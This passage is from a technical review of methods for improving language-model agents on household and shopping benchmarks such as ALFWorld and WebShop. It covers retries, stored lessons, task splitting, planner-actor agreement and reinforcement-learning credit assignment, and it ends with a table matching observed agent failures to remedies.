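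$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would solve 98.6% of tasks at least once in 12 attempts without learning anything. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation can't convert between single-attempt and multi-attempt scores. It predicts that the small untrained model Che and colleagues tested would solve over 99.9% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, but the model solved only 56.2%. Reflexion's 97% should therefore be compared with the scores of other agents that get 12 attempts, not with GPT-5.1's 98.5% on a single attempt.

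The agent also has to know when to stop retrying. ALFWorld signals when a task has succeeded, but an agent in a real shop gets no signal that it bought the wrong size, and it could place 12 orders in 12 attempts.

Retries also seem to help less with shopping than with household tasks. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model in training reads an attempt, picks the turn where it went wrong and retries from there with written advice. With Qwen2.5-7B, the retry earned a higher reward than the original in 73.9% of cases in ALFWorld but only 36.5% in WebShop. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite, with 12.8% in ALFWorld and 31.6% in WebShop, so the advantage in household tasks depends on the model. That advantage may arise because a failed chore often has a single visible cause, whereas WebShop's score doesn't show which requirement the product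 missed.

### When stored lessons repeat a mistake

An agent can also keep its lessons and use them in other tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested this over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. They then froze each agent's memory and gave the agents new tasks, 134 in ALFWorld and 100 in WebShop. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | Gemma 4 31B, WebShop |
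|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 29.3 | 33.3 | 70.4 | 36.0 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Reflexion | 46.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 | 47.3 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Stored lessons | 42.7 | 37.3 | 84.7 | 38.3 | 92.7 | 45.3 |
| Stored trajectories | 41.6 | 45.3 | 84.4 | 50.7 | 96.0 | 48.0 |
| New lessons for each task | 54.7 | 46.3 | 96.0 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

Reflexion improved on ReAct by 17 to 25 points in household tasks and 7 to 12 points in shopping tasks. Storing lessons helped much less with shopping, adding two to four points.

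Wang and colleagues think that stored mistakes can reproduce themselves:

1. The agent stores a false rule, such as "put the egg on the table before heating it".
2. It follows the rule in a later task, and the trajectory records the wrong order.
3. A model reads that trajectory to write new lessons and may arrive at the same false rule.

Deleting the original rule doesn't solve the problem, because the trajectory and the new rule remain. The agent with the hand towel had a similar problem within a single task, when it wrongly wrote in its notes that it couldn't pick up the cloth.

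Their own method, Anti-Persistence, stores only trajectories and outcomes. Before each task, it can give the agent similar trajectories as they are, or have a model turn them into useful routines, an overall plan or warnings. The agent uses this advice once and the scaffold discards it. To choose a type of advice $m$, the scaffold looks up $N$ similar past tasks and calculates

$$U(m)=\hat r(m)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_m}}.$$

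Here $\hat r(m)$ is the average reward this type of advice earned, minus a small penalty for the extra model call. The number of past tasks that used that type is $n_m$, and $c$ controls how strongly the scaffold favors types it has rarely tried. In a constructed example with a hot egg, warnings score 1.19 and a plan scores 0.84, so the scaffold warns the agent to hold the egg before heating it, to heat it before placing it, and to go straight to the microwave.

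The clearest test of discarding lessons after each task compared the same method with an otherwise identical version that stored its advice for later tasks. With stored advice, Llama 4 Scout's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7%. In WebShop, Llama 4 Scout lost 12.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 6.7.

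The evidence that errors in lessons lead to further errors is weaker. A lesson counted as suspect if agents did worse on the tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the settings examined, lessons derived from suspect ones were more often suspect too, but the tasks where agents retrieved them may simply have been harder. In a direct test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, which is only about one task fewer than without lessons.

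Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per new task, against 9.5 for stored trajectories, so writing new advice added almost no calls. Both figures leave out the 500 practice attempts. A builder who already has logs of past attempts can skip much of that practice. Checking lessons before storing them may also help. Qwen3-Coder-Next's WebShop success with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 filtered the lessons.

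### Splitting a task only when the agent struggles

A retry gives the agent the whole task again, even if only one part was too hard. *ADaPT* (2023) splits the task instead, but only if the language model carrying it out struggles. A planner then divides the task into smaller ones, and the method applies the same procedure to each.

If an agent can't complete "put a clean knife in the drawer", the task might be split into "find and take a knife", "clean it" and "put it in the drawer". If the agent still can't find a knife, only the first subtask needs splitting again, perhaps into separate searches of the countertops and the drawers. A strong model that completes the whole task on its first attempt doesn't need the planning step.

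*ADaPT* reports gains of up to 28.3 points in ALFWorld and 27 in WebShop over the methods it was compared with. The gain over the best of those methods may be smaller.

Splitting a task after a failure works only if the agent notices the failure. If it wrongly concludes that it has cleaned a knife, the task won't be split. In WebShop, splitting the task after a wrong purchase is too late. The subtasks also need to share information, such as ReAcTree's record of object locations.

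### Keeping the planner and the actor in agreement

Splitting a task between a planner and an actor creates another way to fail. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the two disagreed about the current state. In one Sokoban puzzle, the planner read the position of a box correctly, but the actor placed it one column too far right. The actor pushed right twice instead of going right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

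To detect this, both models fill in the same short form about the current observation, and a program compares the answers. At least one disagreement occurred in 85% of failed runs. The actor ignored its subgoal in 31.1%, and poor planning or execution ability contributed to 8.4%.

Disagreements occurred in 82.9% of runs where the actor always pursued its subgoal, so the 85% figure doesn't show that disagreement caused all these failures. Experiments that changed the available information are more convincing. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol returned control to the planner 0.4% of the time without the relevant facts and 94.5% of the time with them.

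In the full method, the scaffold pauses the game when the forms conflict and shows both models the disputed facts. The models discuss these facts and revise their answers before play resumes. In MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, a ReAct agent with the smaller GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 31.4% of the time. Adding GPT-5.6-sol as a planner raised this to 38.6%, and having the two models resolve their disagreements raised it to 54.4%. On ordinary computer tasks, the full method scored only about one point higher than the better of the other two setups.

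The problem may be smaller in ALFWorld's text game. When GPT-5.6-sol played both roles, it disagreed with itself in 41.6% of handoffs with screenshots but only 2.5% with text. Two models that agree can also both be wrong, because they can misread the observation in the same way. A single ReAct agent has no handoffs, so it doesn't need this remedy.

### How training assigns credit to single steps

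*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the model's weights. A program has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and updates the weights to make actions from better attempts more likely. In household tasks, the score usually comes only at the end. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), for example, gives 10 points for success, none for failure, and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action.

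The difficulty is deciding which actions deserve the credit. A common method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task from the same starting state. If attempt $\tau_i$ earns reward $R(\tau_i)$, its *advantage* is

$$A^E(\tau_i)=\frac{R(\tau_i)-\text{mean reward of the group}}{F},$$

where $F$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every action in the attempt gets this same value. If an agent finds and washes a knife but puts it in the wrong drawer, GRPO also discourages the washing.

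Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between single actions. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Run a group of attempts and calculate the advantage of each attempt, as in GRPO.
2. Find the states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results.
3. For each of these states, collect the actions that the agent took there.
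4. Give each action a *discounted return*, which is the later reward multiplied by $\gamma$ for every step in between. An action that leads to success sooner earns more.
5. Compare each return with the average for that state, and add the result to the advantage of the attempt.

The return from step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps is

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. A simple table lookup finds the repeated states, so the method needs no extra attempts and adds less than 0.002% to the training time.

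Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two shopping attempts. In one, the agent opens the second product, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In the other, the agent clicks "next" on the same results page and never finds a suitable product. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward of 1 for success, $F=1$ and a purchase immediately after opening the right product, the values are:

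| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Advantage of the action | Advantage of the attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first product | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Open the second product | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Click "next" | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GRPO would give the two product clicks the same value. GiGPO gives the right click a higher value, but the wrong click still gets a positive one because the agent recovered from it. A larger group with more direct purchases would lower that value.

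GiGPO depends on states that recur. If only one action is recorded for a state, its return equals the average and the comparison adds nothing. This could limit the method on live websites, where pages change between visits. The states also have to match in every relevant respect. If the program compared only the latest reply, it could group an agent holding a towel with one holding nothing.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. GiGPO can still learn from a group of successes, since actions that lead to success sooner earn more, but it also learns nothing if every attempt fails and earns no reward. If all tasks are equally hard, an untrained model that succeeds in 4.1% of attempts would fail all eight attempts in about 72% of groups. Once its success rate reaches 95%, it would succeed in all eight in about 66% of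 groups. Both methods are therefore slow when the model almost never succeeds, and GRPO slows down again when it almost always does.

### Results and costs of training

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, avoid the problem of uniform groups by comparing each attempt with a record of earlier attempts at the same task. Their method, LSTAE, needs only one new attempt per task at a time. They compared it with other methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model:

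| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ReAct | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with Reflexion | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with LSTAE | 87.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.3% | 35.9% |

Training helped the small model far more than written lessons did. The comparison with the large models is less fair, since GPT-4o solved 85.1% of the ALFWorld tasks with a better ReAct setup. In WebShop, the trained model beat the 59.6% success rate of human experts from 2022, but its training included many attempts scored by the same program used in the test.

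A separate rerun also found a gain from GiGPO. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% for GRPO and 85.5% for GiGPO in ALFWorld with the same small model. Its own method reached 90.1% in ALFWorld and 71.5% in WebShop. Methods from 2026 have improved on GiGPO by a few points at most in these tests, less than GiGPO improved on GRPO.

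A typical training run takes many attempts. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* uses 250 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 32,000 attempts with up to 50 turns each in ALFWorld. It uses only two GPUs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four for a 7-billion-parameter one, but the agent must be able to fail thousands of times without causing harm. A stronger model is probably cheaper for a few hundred tasks, though a small trained model could pay for itself if the agent does the same chores every day.

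Training can also break down. In one ALFWorld run that Shi and colleagues describe, GRPO stalled at a reward of about 0.4, and the model then drifted far from its original behavior. Their method reached about 0.9. It trains the model only on the steps after the retry diverges from the original attempt, so it doesn't penalize good early steps for a later mistake.

### Whether training carries over to new tasks

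*Agentic Critical Training* tested trained agents in both familiar and new rooms. In *imitation learning*, the model learns to reproduce an expert's actions. The paper adds an earlier stage in which the model sees the expert's action next to one of its own and earns a reward for choosing the expert's. The results for Qwen3-8B are:

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
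|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 50.0% | 39.3% | 15.5% |
| Imitation | 85.7% | 79.9% | 28.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 90.8% | 39.5% |
| Choosing between actions, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 91.5% | 42.8% |

Most of the gain carried over to new rooms. But those rooms contain the same six types of chore, so we can't tell from these scores whether an agent trained to clean and heat objects could also cool one. WebShop success was well below that of the much smaller model in the previous table, so results depend heavily on the training setup.

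The scores by task type give some reason to doubt that the model learned one general routine. In Yao, Yu and colleagues' test, the model trained with GiGPO solved 94.4% of the heating tasks and 79.8% of the cooling tasks. These chores differ mainly in the appliance, so a general routine should have produced closer scores, although the scores varied by several points between training runs.

A developer who expects an agent to face new kinds of chores could train it on five of the six chore types and test it on the sixth. The prompt should list the available commands, or the test will partly measure whether the agent can guess an unfamiliar verb.

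### What a stronger model still gets wrong

A stronger model is often the simplest remedy for text-based household tasks. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.8-27B both solved over 96% of them with ReAct, and gpt-5.2-codex avoided most of the loops that a weaker model got stuck in. When so few tasks fail, an elaborate scaffold can improve results only slightly.

In shopping tasks, by contrast, a larger model does not guarantee good results. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, succeeded in only 17.2% of WebShop tasks with prompting alone. GPT-5.2 reached 26.6% in another study, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B reached 43.3% with ReAct. The setups differ, so these figures do not rank the models. Since GPT-5.2 probably failed mostly by buying nothing, a builder should check whether the agent completes its purchases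 before paying for a larger model.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the most recent frontier models, on a harder set of 157 planning tasks. Of these, 94 were text-based or symbolic, and most of the others required the agent to interpret images. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%. The three open-weight models completed between 19.1% and 31.2%.

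Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, and Astra completed 29, with one attempt at each task. These scores are much lower than those in the text game, but the agents also had to interpret images, so a failure could come from vision or control as well as from planning.

Several of the remaining failures resemble those of older text agents:

- **Wrong destination:** DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the task required "BathtubBasin". Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked up the soap and corrected it.
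- **Stopping too early:** Asked to sit on a couch, Gemini 4 Argon issued the command, declared that it was seated and stopped. The simulator's check failed.
- **Checking without acting:** In ScienceWorld, which is text-only, DeepSeek's model spent three of its eight decision rounds inspecting the state and left 89 steps unused. Opus 5.5 recognized that a blue jay's egg counted as an animal and finished the task.

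More computation didn't always help. When Qwen-27B reviewed its answers to 18 spatial questions, it corrected one and changed two correct answers to wrong ones. Using a second model looks more promising. Astra solved 126 of the planning tasks, Gemini 4 Argon solved 11 that Astra didn't, and the other eight models added only five more. But a scaffold would have to detect Astra's failures to benefit from this, and Huang and colleagues counted the combined successes only after the runs.

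### Matching the remedy to the failure

For each failure, the table gives the remedy that needs the fewest resources among those that have improved results in an experiment. It starts with changes to the prompt, which need the fewest, and ends with training. The figures come from different models and setups, so they can't be used to rank the remedies by effect.

| Observed failure | Cheapest remedy with evidence | Result | When it may not be enough |
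|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't word its commands | List the admissible actions | Che and colleagues: 0.02% → 11.5% for an untrained 7B model | The agent ignores the list or chooses useless actions |
| It doesn't know the preconditions | Put the environment's rules in the prompt | Song and Hoehndorf: 21% → 86% for GPT-4o | Nobody has written the rules down |
| It loses track of its situation | Ask it to relate its state to the goal before each action | ReflAct: 29.1% → 60.5% for Llama 3.1 8B | The agent misreads its own state |
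| It forgets options while shopping | Have it write the current page and selected options instead of a thought | StateAct: 26% → 31% on average in WebShop | The missing attribute isn't on the page |
| It mishandles coupons and budgets | Turn on the model's reasoning | ComboShoppingBench: 14.4% → 61.2% for GPT-5.5 | The model makes arithmetic errors; use a program |
| It can't match the user's word to an object | Match the word to objects as the agent finds them | BINDIntent: 31.7% → 52.8% for Qwen3-14B on reworded tasks | The requested object isn't there |
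| It repeats failed commands | Add a model that infers the state from earlier replies | ACCORD: 77 → 85 of 109 tasks for GPT-5-mini | The inferred state is wrong |
| Old lessons mislead it | Keep the trajectories and write new lessons for each task | Wang and colleagues: 26.7% → 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout | The agent has no relevant experience |
| It fails a task that it can safely restart | Retry with a written lesson | *Reflexion*: about 75% → 97% within 12 attempts | There is no success signal, or failure is costly |
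| The whole task is too hard, but its parts aren't | Split it after a failure | *ADaPT*: up to 28.3 points more in ALFWorld | The agent doesn't notice that it failed |
| Planner and actor disagree about the state | Compare their reports and show them the conflict | Li and colleagues: 38.6% → 54.4% in MiniGrid | Both make the same mistake |
| A small model fails most of a fixed set of chores | Train it with reinforcement learning | GiGPO: 12.8% → 86.7% in ALFWorld | The model almost never succeeds, or the chores change |
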